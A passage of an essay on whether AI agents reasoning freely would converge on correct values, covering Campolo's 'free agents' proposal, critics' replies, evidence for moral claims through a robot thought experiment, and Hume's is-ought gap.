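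How an agent reasons can also depend on where it learnt to reason. *Free agents* gives the example of Alfred, who believes he is immune to bias but grew up in a cult that shaped even his idea of a good argument.

Campolo expects some convergence between agents that start differently, but doesn't know how much, and would use experiments to find out how much the starting point matters. As evidence that values aren't arbitrary, he cites the philosopher Michael Huemer, who argues that there has been a historical trend towards liberal values. Byrnes answers that people tend to call whatever direction history took "progress", and that globalisation may leave as few as one independent case. He also points to the treatment of farm animals, which he thinks is worse than ever.

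Another commenter noted that people have also converged on jeans and Coca-Cola. In the legend of the Septuagint, the Greek translation of the Hebrew Bible, some seventy scholars worked in isolation and produced the same text. Their agreement would be impressive only because they couldn't copy one another. Current language models are trained on much of the same internet text, so agreement among five of them is much weaker evidence than it may seem.

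### What would count as evidence about value?

If the sorting robot wrongly believes that command 3 closes the gripper, it can find out by trying the command once, but no command can show it that it is wrong to believe the animal's pain doesn't matter. A commenter on *Free agents* proposed that the agent assign probabilities to several possible evaluations and update them as evidence arrives, and then asked what the evidence would be.

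Suppose the robot gives 50% to "burning an animal is wrong" and 50% to "it isn't". It expects the same flames and cries either way, so watching a crate burn doesn't change the probabilities. The robot can learn something from people's reactions if it assumes that they track what is right. If people condemn 80% of wrong actions and 30% of harmless ones, seeing them condemn the burning raises the probability that it is wrong to 73%. But the robot can't measure these rates without already knowing which actions are wrong.

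Campolo grants that a free agent might have to rely on human intuitions because nothing more reliable is available. The agent would then be learning from people again, and could still come to approve of witch hunts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested in its answer that careful reasoning and consistency checks can correct moral errors, much as science corrects errors about the world. These methods can remove contradictions, but an evaluation that ranked yellow above everything else could be consistent. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* concludes that the right attitude for now is uncertainty, since every theory of what values are rests on flawed or inconclusive arguments.

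### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. "Burning hurts the animal" doesn't imply that the robot ought to set the crate aside. That conclusion also requires a premise such as "one ought to prevent pain", which no list of facts about nerves, flames or feelings contains.

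Campolo concedes that the conclusion may not follow logically. He says he is asking a practical question about what agents of a certain kind will do, and he invites critics to make their own predictions. An engineer can accept this, since a robot that reliably spares animals is useful whether or not anyone can derive an "ought".

But the reply also limits what an experiment could establish. If every free agent spared the animal, that would reveal something about how such agents work, but whether they were right would remain an open question. If they all burnt it, most people would look for a fault in the agents rather than conclude that the animal didn't matter, and so would be judging the agents by a standard they already had.
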